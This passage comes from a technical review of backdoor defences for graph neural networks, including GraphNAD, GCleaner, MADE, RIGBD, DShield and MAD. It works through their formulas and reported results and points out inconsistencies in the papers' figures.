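Because 3% clean data gives the student little to learn from, GraphNAD also compares how the representations change from one layer to another. For layers i and j it computes:

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|_2}$$

It does this for the teacher and the student, and measures the difference with a sliced Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. It takes a lot of computation in many dimensions but little along a line, where one can sort both sets and compare them in order. The sliced version projects the points onto many lines and averages the results. For example, if the teacher's points on one line are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and the student's are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the distance on that line is √(0.02/3), or about 0.08.

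Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already applied a similar idea to images in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*. They extended NAD by matching the relations between attention maps at different layers. They argued that NAD compares only maps of the same layer and leaves a non-negligible ASR. Their version lowered the ASR by up to 94.85% more than NAD did.

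GraphNAD's full loss adds the attention term and the relation term to the ordinary classification loss, all with equal weight.

### GraphNAD's results

The tests used three attacks and a clean set of 3%. The table gives the ASR and the clean accuracy, averaged over the attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | GraphNAD |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 78.2 / 71.6 | 1.5 / 71.1 |
| COLLAB | 83.8 / 79.9 | 0.6 / 75.6 |
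| AIDS | 86.1 / 98.4 | 0.6 / 98.5 |
| Fingerprint | 96.9 / 61.0 | 1.8 / 59.4 |

Zhang and colleagues state that accuracy fell by less than 5%, but it fell by 5.7 points in one test on COLLAB. They don't include GCleaner among their baselines, although several of them also worked on GCleaner. The two methods can be partly compared because both papers report identical undefended figures for two attacks on COLLAB. Against random subgraphs, GCleaner left an ASR of 2.46% and an accuracy of 79.14%, while GraphNAD left 0.74% and 75.14%. Against motifs, the figures were 4.93% and 77.84% for GCleaner, and 0.49% and 74.00% for GraphNAD. GraphNAD removed slightly more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about four more points.

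The ablation on AIDS gave these results:

| Added to the classification loss | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.66% | 91.18% |
| Relation term | 10.31% | 90.00% |
| Attention term | 3.61% | 89.71% |
| Both | 0.62% | 97.50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the relation term preserves accuracy and the attention term reduces it. But the difference between 90.00% and 89.71% is one molecule if the test set has 340. That size fits the first three accuracies, which would mean 310, 306 and 305 correct predictions. The last accuracy matches 273 out of 280 but no whole number out of 340, so the full method seems to have been tested on a different set. The jump of more than seven points may therefore have little to do with combining the terms.

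The GraphNAD experiments also tried different pairs of layers, and using every pair gave the lowest ASR in most tests. One option compared only layers three apart, but GraphNAD's stated depth is three layers, so it has no such pair unless the input counts as a layer.

It is hard to explain why GraphNAD improves so much on plain distillation. On PROTEINS, fine-tuning a GIN on 5% clean data left an ASR of 42.45%, so a teacher fine-tuned on 3% probably still has much of the backdoor. A student that copied this teacher exactly would satisfy both of GraphNAD's extra terms and keep the backdoor too. Plain distillation gave roughly that result, with an ASR of 41.08%, but GraphNAD reached 1.49% against the same attack.

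Early stopping accounts for it in NAD, but Zhang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and mention no early stopping. The 33 proteins in the clean set fit into one batch, so each epoch made only one update, and 30 updates may have been too few for the student to copy the teacher closely. Measuring the ASR of both networks after each epoch would show whether this was the reason.

### How clean the data must be

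Distillation needs only a small clean set instead of a large one, but the defender must be able to trust it. If a graph in that set carries the attacker's trigger, GCleaner's second term trains the student to copy the teacher's response to that graph, which may still be the target label.

A student can learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) poisoned only the images used for distillation. The poisoned images carried a trigger, and Ma altered them so that a clean teacher gave them the target label. The student then learned to connect the trigger with that label.

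Even trustworthy data and a clean teacher may not be enough to erase a backdoor. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which studies networks that sort images into groups without labels, used a teacher trained on unpoisoned data and a screened clean set of about 10%. Fifty epochs of distillation raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%, but some images were still in the wrong group. *BackWeak* (2025), which presents an image attack with faint triggers, also tested it against NAD and argues that defences built to purify poisoned weights fail against such triggers.

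Data from a different source can serve as a fallback, but it has drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues ran GraphNAD on AIDS with molecules from the NCI1 dataset, the ASR for random subgraphs was 18.04%, well above the "approximately 10%" in their summary. With data from NCI109, the ASR was between 0% and 8%, but accuracy fell to between 81% and 89%. Two of those accuracies are within two percentage points of 80%, the larger class's share. If the target was the smaller class, the networks may have reached a low ASR by almost never predicting it.

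### Later tests on graphs

Independent tests would help to resolve these doubts, but recent comparisons of graph defences leave out both GCleaner and GraphNAD. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) covers the most relevant kind of data and tests seven other defences. *BadGCL* (2026) tests five others on a citation network. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) excludes defences for graph classification because it studies attacks on individual nodes.

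The experiments on GCleaner and GraphNAD are all limited to graph classification. The GraphNAD paper claims in one passage that its method also protects node classification, but its conclusion lists this as an open problem. The manuscript still has template text in place of the conference name.

The most similar published method is *GDetox*, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. It uses distillation to purify graph encoders, networks that learn to represent graphs or nodes without labels. Against seven attacks, it reduced the ASR to 4% and lowered performance by less than 2%, on both node and graph tasks. *GDetox* uses a different method on a different kind of model, so its results support using teachers on graphs but do not confirm those of GCleaner or GraphNAD.

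## Finding the poisoned graphs and nodes in the training data

GCleaner and GraphNAD repair a model that already has a backdoor. A defender who trains their own model on tampered data can instead search for the poisoned examples. Precision and recall measure how well such a search works. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the search flags.

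### Isolation by early loss

The best-known method for finding poisoned images is the isolation step of anti-backdoor learning (ABL), published in 2021. It relies on the observation that a network learns poisoned images sooner than clean ones, because a single patch predicts the label of every poisoned image, while classifying clean images requires many different features.

ABL widens this gap by changing the loss during the first epochs of training:

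$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

Here ℓ is an example's ordinary loss and γ is a threshold. With γ = 0.5, training lowers a loss of 0.8 as usual but raises a loss of 0.3. This keeps most clean images near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to drop well below it. The defender then isolates the examples with the lowest loss.

Lin and colleagues tried this step on graphs, using the GTA attack. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs and isolated 10%, so precision and recall are equal, and random selection would score 10% on both. The table also gives results for MADE, their own method.

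| Dataset | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 34.0% | 82.0% |
| PROTEINS | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10.1% | 92.1% |
| ENZYMES | 92.9% | 93.8% |

ABL's isolation step worked nearly as well as MADE's on two of the four datasets. On PROTEINS_full it did no better than chance, although the task is the same as on PROTEINS (separating enzymes from other proteins). Graph data alone therefore can't explain its failures.

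### Do GNNs learn triggers faster?

Lin and colleagues blame the failures on learning speed. They plotted the first ten epochs of training and saw little difference between poisoned and clean graphs. But the plots are for PROTEINS, where low loss identified the poisoned graphs 90% of the time. Plots for AIDS and PROTEINS_full would be more informative.

The GCleaner paper contains conflicting statements about how fast a model learns backdoored data. When they introduce trigger recovery, Zhang and colleagues write that a model learns backdoored data "much faster" than clean data. Later, trying to explain why ABL left an ASR of 20% to 55% on AIDS, they write that message passing makes graph triggers "less likely to be learned fast". They don't report training curves to support either statement.

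Both could be true if GNNs learn triggers faster than they learn clean graphs but slower than image networks learn triggers. That wouldn't explain ABL's failure, though, because ABL only requires the model to learn the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones in the same dataset.

The difficulty of the clean task may matter more. Undefended networks classify about 96% of clean AIDS molecules correctly, so many clean molecules probably reach a low loss early, which makes the poisoned ones hard to distinguish. On ENZYMES, clean accuracy is only 36%, so an example with a low loss stands out. PROTEINS_full doesn't fit this explanation, because its clean accuracy is about the same as on PROTEINS.

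### MADE's homophily score

MADE looks mainly at how similar the linked nodes in each graph are. A graph's homophily score is the average cosine similarity over its set of edges E:

$$\mathrm{homo}(G) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Suppose three of a molecule's 16 bonds belong to a trigger. If those three have a similarity of 0.30 and the other 13 have 0.98, the molecule's score is (3 × 0.30 + 13 × 0.98)/16, or about 0.85. Lin and colleagues measured the same average for molecules in the AIDS dataset with GTA triggers, and 0.98 for clean molecules. In the three protein datasets, the averages were 0.81 to 0.90 with a trigger and 0.99 without one.

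MADE flags a graph if its score is more than one standard deviation from the mean of the training set. In the AIDS dataset, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 for poisoned molecules and 0.02 for clean ones. When 10% of the molecules are poisoned, the whole set has a mean of 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.047. The lower cut-off is therefore 0.92, so MADE flags the molecule in the example. The upper cut-off is 1.01, which no score can reach.

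This rule flags some graphs even without an attack. In a clean version of the AIDS dataset, the cut-off would be 0.96, and about a sixth of the molecules would fall below it if the scores followed a normal distribution.

The score of 0.98 for clean molecules is surprisingly high, because many bonds join different elements. If each element had its own feature and atoms had no others, a bond between carbon and oxygen would have a similarity of 0. Lin and colleagues must have encoded the atoms differently, and their score might work less well with other features.

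### How much the score contributes

The homophily cut-off usually flags too few graphs to fill the isolated set, so MADE adds the graphs with the lowest loss after a short warm-up. It uses the ordinary loss because Lin and colleagues found that flipping the loss's sign, as ABL does, can prevent GNNs from converging.

In an appendix, the MADE paper tests the two criteria separately on the AIDS dataset, ranking molecules by homophily, lowest first, instead of using the cut-off. The table shows how many poisoned molecules each method found, assuming that 200 of the 2,000 were poisoned, because the paper's percentages then correspond to whole numbers of molecules.

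| Molecules isolated | Lowest loss | Lowest homophily | Both | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 89 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | 76 | 162 | 164 | 200 |
| 300 | 118 | 176 | 178 | 200 |
| 400 | 152 | 180 | 190 | 200 |

The appendix appears to swap precision and recall. For 100 isolated molecules, it gives the combined method a recall of 90% and a precision of 45%. But 100 molecules can include at most half of the 200 poisoned ones, so recall can't exceed 50%. The 90% must be the precision. The appendix's formulas for the maximum values have the same swap, and they also take the larger of two numbers where they should take the smaller. For an isolation rate r and an injection rate α, the correct limits are:

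$$\text{precision} \le \min(1,\, \alpha/r), \qquad \text{recall} \le \min(1,\, r/\alpha)$$

MADE relies almost entirely on homophily to find poisoned molecules. When it isolates 200 molecules, it finds 162 poisoned ones using homophily alone and 164 when the loss criterion is added. Dropping ABL's change of sign and using the ordinary loss also helps little, raising the number found from 68 to 76.

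In their main test, Lin and colleagues set the isolation rate equal to the injection rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. A defender who guesses 20% when the true rate is 10% finds 190 of the 200 poisoned molecules, but also isolates 210 clean ones.

### Triggers that resemble their victims

This score detects GTA easily because GTA, unlike UGBA, doesn't match its triggers to their victims. If the three trigger bonds in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.90, the molecule would score 0.965. That is above even the 0.96 cut-off for clean data, so MADE's homophily test would miss it.

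UGBA, however, attacks node classification, where MADE compares predicted labels instead of features. For each node, MADE calculates the fraction of other nodes within two steps that the model gives the same label. Suppose the model gives the target label to a poisoned paper and its three trigger nodes, but another label to the five real papers nearby. The poisoned paper scores 3/8, or 0.375, however similar the features are. A clean paper surrounded by papers of its own class scores 1.

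This version should still work against UGBA when the victims come from other classes. It is less promising against clean-label attacks, because a victim from the target class probably has neighbours from that class too, so the labels would agree. Lin and colleagues report a low ASR for the complete defence against UGBA, but not what share of the isolated nodes was poisoned.

### Dropping edges at random

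RIGBD, another defence for node classification, tests how much each node's prediction depends on its links. If a node receives the target label only because of a trigger, cutting its link to the trigger should change the prediction sharply.

In the RIGBD paper, Zhang and colleagues first tested this idea by removing one link at a time. They trained a two-layer GCN on a version of OGB-arxiv poisoned by DPGBA, an attack whose triggers imitate ordinary nodes. Removing a link to a trigger changed the prediction far more than removing a link between clean nodes.

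Testing links one by one is slow, because the model has to process a node's whole neighbourhood again after each removal. RIGBD instead deletes each edge in the graph with probability β, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this K times. On OGB-arxiv, ten rounds took 0.09 seconds, compared with 42.56 seconds for the one-by-one method. The score for node i is:

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^k\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

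Here p_i contains the predicted probability of each class with all edges in place, and p_i^k contains the probabilities in round k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and increases as they become more different.

Suppose there are two classes, and the model's confidence in the target label falls from 95% to 10% when the trigger disappears. The divergence is then 1.99. If its confidence in a clean paper's label falls from 90% to 85%, the divergence is 0.01. In the main experiments, β is 0.5 and K is 20, so a single trigger link disappears in about ten of the 20 rounds. The poisoned paper then scores about 20, while the clean paper scores about 0.2 even if its prediction shifts by that much in every round.

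### Why RIGBD omits self-connections

In an ordinary GCN, deleting edges gives a node's own features more weight. Suppose a layer averages a node's value with those of its neighbours, and a clean node with a value of 5 has four neighbours with a value of 1. The average is 9/5, or 1.8. If the node loses two neighbours, the average rises to 7/3, or about 2.33. This changes the node's representation and may change its prediction too.

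RIGBD's detector leaves out the self-connection by using A instead of Ã in the numerator of the GCN layer. In the example, the neighbours' average is then 1 before and after the deletion. Leaving out the node's own features makes classification less accurate, but the detector is used only to find unstable nodes. The classifier the defender trains afterwards can still use self-connections.

If RIGBD randomly deletes all of a node's edges in a round, it restores them for that round. This can hide victims with few neighbours, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. A victim whose only neighbour is a trigger node never loses the trigger. If the victim also has one real neighbour, the trigger is absent in a quarter of the rounds instead of half, because RIGBD restores both edges whenever it deletes both.

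### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues support the method with theorems that assume a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its label, the features are independent of one another, and no feature exceeds a fixed size B. Independence is doubtful when the nodes are papers, since words on the same subject tend to occur together, but the proofs don't seem to need it.

According to the first theorem, randomly deleting edges doesn't change a clean node's expected output from one layer without self-connections, before the activation function. Each neighbour survives with probability 1 − β, and the expected number of neighbours shrinks by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The result is exact for a plain average as long as at least one neighbour remains, because every neighbour is equally likely to survive. It is only approximate for the GCN's weights, because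 the proof replaces the random number of neighbours with its expected value.

A stable average could still hide large changes in individual rounds. The second theorem limits these:

$$P\left(\|h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\|_2 \ge t\right) \le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_k\, t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the output in round k is at least t away from its expected value. M is the number of features, d_k is the number of neighbours left and ρ measures how much the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound falls as d_k rises, so nodes with many neighbours should be more stable.

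However, the bound is too loose to be useful for typical papers. Cora has 1,433 binary features and an average of four links per paper. The largest possible distance with those features is ρB√M. The bound at that distance is 2M·exp(−d_k/2), which is 388 for a paper with four remaining neighbours. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a paper would need at least 16 remaining neighbours for the bound to be informative.

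Experiments, not the two theorems, provide the evidence that poisoned nodes are unstable and that a whole network's predictions for clean nodes are stable. Against UGBA, clean Cora papers with one to three neighbours had average scores between 0.51 and 0.66, while poisoned papers averaged 12.70. The gap was smaller on Texas, a small graph with low homophily, where the clean averages were 0.65 to 1.48 and the poisoned average was 4.10.

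### Triggers with two links

A test that removes edges one at a time can miss a trigger connected to its victim node by two edges. Removing either edge leaves the other in place, so the victim keeps the target label and looks stable. On OGB-arxiv, the test missed most two-edge triggers for this reason.

Random deletion can remove both edges in the same round. With β = 0.5, the probability of this is 0.25 per round, so it happens about five times in 20 rounds. The chance that it never happens is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues compared the two tests by removing the nodes each one flagged and training an ordinary GNN on the rest. With two-link triggers, the ASR was almost 40% lower after random deletion than after the one-by-one test.

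Each extra link halves the chance that a round removes them all. With five links, the chance is 1 in 32, so more often than not, none of 20 rounds would remove all five.

### Setting RIGBD's cut-off

Unlike ABL and MADE, RIGBD doesn't need an estimate of the injection rate. It sorts the labelled nodes by score, highest first, and assumes that the top node has the target label. It then goes down the list until it finds two nodes in a row with other labels, and flags every node with a higher score than the first of those two.

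If the labels in order are 5, 5, 5, 2, 5, 5, 3, 1, the target label is 5 and the cut-off is the score of the node labelled 3. RIGBD flags the six nodes with higher scores, including the one labelled 2. In a clean graph, the most unstable nodes usually have mixed labels, so RIGBD flags few of them. Training RIGBD on six clean graphs lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary GCN.

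The table gives recall and then precision, in per cent.

| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.2 / 94.0 | 96.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| PubMed | 82.0 / 90.5 | 88.7 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 91.0 |
| Flickr | 69.5 / 98.1 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 100 |
| OGB-arxiv | 84.9 / 90.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 90.5 / 93.9 |

Recall was 69.5% against GTA on Flickr and 66.2% in a separate test on PubMed with 240 triggers, although Zhang and colleagues write that it always exceeds 80%.

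GTA's triggers are the easiest to recognise by their features, but RIGBD found the smallest share of them on all four datasets. GTA was the weakest attack on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, with ASRs of 88% and 75%. Removing a trigger that has less influence on the prediction causes a smaller change, so RIGBD may be missing the least effective triggers.

Clean-label attacks are a more serious problem. If a victim node really belongs to the target class, the model may give it the target label even without the trigger. Deleting the trigger's link then changes little, so the node gets a low score.

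### DShield's two comparisons

*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looks for both kinds of attack on node classification. When an attacker changes a victim node's label, the new label no longer fits the node's features and position in the graph. DShield detects this mismatch by training two models on the poisoned graph. One is an ordinary GNN that learns from the labels, and the other is a self-supervised model that learns to represent the nodes without them.

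DShield then compares nodes that have the same label. For each pair, it measures the distance between their representations in both models and calculates:

$$D_s = \max(D_{\text{self-supervised}} - D_{\text{labelled}},\, 0)$$

If a poisoned paper and a clean paper with the target label are 9 units apart in the self-supervised model but 2 units apart in the model trained with labels, D_s is 9 − 2 = 7. For two clean papers at distances of 3 and 2, it is 1. A high D_s reflects a wrong label rather than a trigger, so this comparison could also flag papers that someone mislabelled by accident.

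For clean-label attacks, DShield measures which features the ordinary GNN relies on to classify each node. The two clean-label attacks that Yu and colleagues studied alter the features of the nodes they poison, and the backdoored model relies heavily on the altered features. The features it relies on therefore vary less among poisoned nodes than among clean ones. As printed, the rule for selecting features keeps a feature if increasing it would increase the loss. Such a feature is evidence against the label, so the sign is probably reversed.

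DShield combines both sets of distances, giving more weight to the set that varies more. For each label, it then uses a clustering algorithm to find one group containing more than half of the nodes with that label, and treats the rest as suspicious. This only works if the attacker has poisoned less than half of the nodes with the target label. Some clean nodes will also fall outside the main group, so DShield tries to identify the target label and keeps the suspicious nodes with other labels.

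On Cora, DShield reduced the ASR to 1.33% with an accuracy of 82.15%. Prune, the next best of the six other defences, left an ASR of 54.47%. Yu and colleagues ran 21 attacks in all and report an ASR below 10% in most cases.

Yu and colleagues also criticise XGBD, an earlier detector that uses an explanation tool to find the small subgraph behind each prediction. XGBD treats a node as poisoned if that subgraph alone is enough to predict the node's label with low loss. They object that GNNs also rely on small subgraphs for clean nodes.

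### MAD's three signals

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAD, which combines three simple measurements to look for trigger nodes as well as their victim nodes.

One is the standard deviation of the numbers in a node's feature list. Many attacks generate triggers with a small neural network, which can produce feature values that are unusual for the dataset even when their direction matches the victim's. Another is the distance between the representations of two linked nodes. The last is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is low when the model is very confident:

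$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Trigger nodes and their victims tend to have low prediction entropy because the backdoor makes the model unusually confident. With seven classes, a prediction that gives one class 98% and splits the rest equally among the others has an entropy of 0.13, compared with 1.15 if the leading class gets 70%.

MAD removes the most extreme 3% by each measurement on Cora and PubMed, and 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. On Cora, 3% is about 81 papers. The attacker poisons only ten papers, and triggers usually have three nodes, so at most 40 nodes are part of the attack. At least half of the nodes flagged by each of the two node measurements must therefore be clean. Removing them lowers accuracy only slightly, perhaps because training doesn't depend on the papers the model is already most confident about.

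| Attack | ASR without a defence | ASR with MAD |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.5–93.5% | 0–3.8% |
| UGBA | 89.0–98.4% | 0–2.1% |
| DPGBA | 91.9–97.7% | 0–0.7% |
| Clean-label UGBA | 78.6–99.6% | 0–3.8% |

Each measurement used alone also greatly reduced DPGBA's ASR, although the distance between linked nodes left the ASR at about 15% on OGB-arxiv. Zhao and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so it is unclear how many trigger nodes MAD found. They also recommend tuning the cut-offs for each dataset, which is difficult for a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

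RIGBD did much worse in the same experiments than in its own paper. Its ASR was between 5.5% and 12.8%, compared with almost zero in the original tests, and its accuracy was about 3 to 7 points below that of an undefended model. Neither the smaller number of poisoned nodes nor the choice of networks explains the difference. The RIGBD paper reported an ASR of 0.05% with ten triggers on Cora, and similar results with a GAT and GraphSAGE.

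Several of the figures for Prune in the comparison with MAD match those in the RIGBD paper to two decimal places, even though the RIGBD experiments on Cora used 40 poisoned papers instead of ten. At least some of the baseline results were therefore probably copied from earlier work and may not be comparable with MAD's.

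## Unlearning while the model is trained

A defender who deletes the suspicious graphs or nodes and trains on the rest can still end up with a backdoored model, because the search usually misses some of the poisoned examples. ABL, MADE and RIGBD therefore keep the suspicious examples and train the model not to predict the labels they came with.

### Gradient ascent in ABL

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it. After isolating the examples with the lowest loss, ABL continues training the same model with both:

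$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Because of the minus sign, lowering the total raises the loss on the isolated examples, so the model becomes less likely to give them the target label.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that isolating only 1% of the training images is enough even when the attacker has poisoned 50%. This can work because the formula averages the isolated and remaining examples separately. Suppose 160 of 1,600 training examples are poisoned and ABL isolates 16 of them. The other 144 make up 9% of the remaining 1,584 examples, and so 9% of that group's average. The 16 isolated examples make up all of the other average, so they outweigh the missed ones by 11 to 1. With 800 poisoned examples, the ratio is still 2 to 1. All the poisoned examples also share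 a target label, so weakening the link to that label for a few weakens it for the rest.

On images, Li and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as training on clean data, with an ASR close to random guessing.

Gradient ascent, however, has no natural stopping point, because it can raise the usual loss without limit. That loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to an example's label. The table shows how strongly one isolated example pushes down the raw score for its label. The last column is for MADE, which lowers p itself instead of ln p.

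| p | ABL: 1 − p | MADE: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

ABL's updates are strongest after the model has stopped giving the attacker's label, while a clean example classified with 99% confidence counteracts them with a strength of only 0.01. Training can therefore damage the clean task considerably before the two effects balance. This problem also occurs with images. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses gradient ascent on poisoned images, but adds a penalty on changes to the weights so that the model doesn't unlearn too much.

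### The cost of unlearning whole graphs

Lin and colleagues tested gradient ascent on PROTEINS with different shares of the poisoned graphs. Using more than 40% of these graphs removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by over 15%.

A poisoned graph is mostly clean. If three of a molecule's 16 atoms belong to the trigger, the other 13 still contain useful information about its class. Gradient ascent applies to the label of the whole molecule, so it can weaken the model's response to all 16 atoms.

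This explanation fits some poisoned graphs better than others. If a graph really belongs to the target class, gradient ascent trains the model against a correct label. If it comes from another class, its clean part is evidence against the target label, and lowering that label's probability is correct. About 60% of the proteins in PROTEINS belong to the larger class, so if that class is the target and the attacker chose victims at random, most victims would really belong to it. Testing gradient ascent separately on the two groups would show how much of the damage comes from each.

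### ABL's results on graphs

The table gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, again averaged over three networks. These results come from the same experiments as the earlier ones for fine-tuning and ANP.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graph classification* | | | |
| AIDS | 99.9 / 96.4 | 33.0 / 90.1 | 2.7 / 93.9 |
| PROTEINS | 100 / 68.4 | 46.4 / 48.6 | 0.0 / 71.8 |
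| PROTEINS_full | 98.3 / 71.6 | 40.5 / 50.7 | 0.0 / 69.5 |
| ENZYMES | 100 / 35.6 | 26.7 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 39.6 |
| *Node classification* | | | |
| Cora | 90.3 / 80.4 | 67.7 / 74.5 | 1.7 / 76.4 |
| PubMed | 82.6 / 81.7 | 61.2 / 70.5 | 3.3 / 79.5 |
| OGB-arxiv | 64.8 / 62.1 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 0.0 / 59.7 |
| Flickr | 85.3 / 44.0 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 0.3 / 41.0 |

Results varied widely between networks, which the averages do not show. On AIDS, ABL left the GCN's ASR at 98.80% but reduced it to almost zero in the GAT and GraphSAGE, whose accuracy fell by about ten points.

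On ENZYMES, which has six classes, all three networks had an accuracy of 16.67%, the chance level. Their ASRs were 40%, 0% and 40%. Lin and colleagues averaged five runs, so these figures are what we would expect if, in each run, the network predicted the same class for every graph. That class would have been the target in two runs for the first network, none for the second and two for the third.

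The PROTEINS results fit the same pattern. As the earlier figures for collapsed networks suggest, the larger class probably made up 66.42% of the test set and the smaller one 33.57%. If one run always chose the larger class and four always chose the smaller, the average accuracy would be (66.42 + 4 × 33.57)/5, or 40.14%, which is exactly the accuracy reported for GraphSAGE. Its ASR was 20%, or one run in five. These ASRs therefore measure how often ABL's networks collapsed into the target class and provide almost no information about the backdoor.

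ABL did better in the GCleaner experiments. Averaged over four attacks, it left an ASR of 21% on Bitcoin, 27% on COLLAB, 39% on AIDS and 14% on Fingerprint, lower than Prune and randomised smoothing on all four datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on AIDS, 7.1 on Fingerprint and about 4.4 on each of the other two. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to gradient ascent. They argue that graph features depend on one another, so the model forgets normal features along with the trigger.

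The RIGBD paper contains a third set of results, which differ sharply from those in the MADE paper. The next table shows both sets for a GCN attacked with UGBA.

| Dataset | ABL in the MADE paper | ABL in the RIGBD paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.9 / 80.8 | 15.1 / 81.5 |
| PubMed | 88.2 / 78.1 | 28.6 / 84.4 |
| Flickr | 20.0 / 31.3 | 15.3 / 41.7 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0 / 35.8 | 34.3 / 64.9 |

The attacks were about equally strong on Cora, with an ASR of at least 98% before any defence. The number of poisoned nodes differed, but that probably can't explain a gap of more than 80 points. ABL's isolation rate, loss threshold and switching point all affect the result, and the RIGBD paper criticises the need to tune the isolation rate by hand. ABL is still a common baseline, including in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), so a new defence's advantage over it may partly reflect how carefully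 the researchers tuned ABL.

### MADE's projection

MADE is designed to hide the trigger inside a poisoned graph while keeping the clean part. It starts from a difference in how trigger nodes and clean nodes vary.

Lin and colleagues put the features of all the trigger nodes into one matrix and those of the clean nodes into another, with one row per node. They computed the singular values of each matrix, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. For trigger nodes, the singular values fell quickly after the first few, which means their features lie mostly along a few directions. The features of clean nodes were spread more evenly.

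Suppose every trigger node's features are a multiple of (1, 1). A projection onto the perpendicular direction (1, −1) gives 0 for all of them, but it gives (3 − 1)/√2, or 1.41, for a clean node with features (3, 1). MADE adds a small learned layer, called a projection head, that is meant to find such directions:

$$p_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{HEAD}\left(h_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Here h is the representation of node i at layer k. However, none of MADE's training losses involves singular values, so the projection head will learn these directions only if doing so lowers the losses. Lin and colleagues don't check whether it does.

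### From node scores to edge masks

MADE scores each node by the average cosine similarity between its projection and those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{score}^{(k)}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \cos\left(p_i^{(k)},\, p_j^{(k)}\right)$$

It treats the 90% of nodes with the highest scores as clean. An edge between two clean nodes keeps its full weight, while any other edge is multiplied by the similarity of its two ends:

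$$m_{ij}^{(k)} = \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both clean} \\ \cos\left(p_i^{(k)},\, p_j^{(k)}\right) A_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As an example, take a chain of three atoms, T–P–Q, where T is the trigger.

| Atom | Projection | Node score |
|---|---|---|
| T | (0.1, 0) | 0.28 |
| P | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28 + 0.94)/2 = 0.61 |
| Q | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 |

If MADE treats P and Q as clean but not T, the mask is 1 for the edge P–Q and 0.28 for the edge T–P. In the earlier GCN example, a trigger atom passed 0.29 of its value to a clean neighbour. This mask would reduce that share to 0.08, which weakens the trigger but does not remove it.

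T's projection is very short, as the singular values would suggest, but its length doesn't affect the mask because cosine similarity depends only on direction. T would get the same score with a projection of (10, 0). MADE detects T because its projection points in a different direction from P's. Several linked trigger atoms with similar projections would give each other high scores, which could keep MADE from detecting the ones in the middle of the trigger.

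The 90% setting also limits MADE on small graphs. In a molecule of 16 atoms, it leaves only one or two atoms outside the clean group, so MADE must count at least one atom of a three-atom trigger as clean.

### MADE's three losses

MADE trains the projection head and the network on the isolated graphs and on the set it has picked out as clean. For an isolated graph with label y, the adversarial loss is the probability of that label with the masks on:

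$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(f(A, X, m)\right)[y]$$

Lowering this from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the model much less likely to give the target label. Unlike ABL's loss, it can't go below 0, and its effect on training weakens as the probability approaches 0.

For a graph in the clean set, the natural loss is the ordinary classification loss with the masks on. MADE adds a smoothing loss that compares the output with and without the masks:

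$$\mathcal{L}_{clean} = \mathrm{CE}\left(f(A, X, m),\, y\right) + \lambda\left\|f(A, X, m) - f(A, X)\right\|_2$$

Suppose the class scores for a clean molecule are (2.0, 0.5) with the masks and (1.7, 0.9) without them, and the first class is correct. The natural loss is 0.20 and the distance between the outputs is 0.5. With the default λ of 5, the smoothing term adds 2.5, so in this case it far outweighs the natural loss. The smoothing term penalizes masks that delete useful edges in clean graphs.

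### How well MADE works

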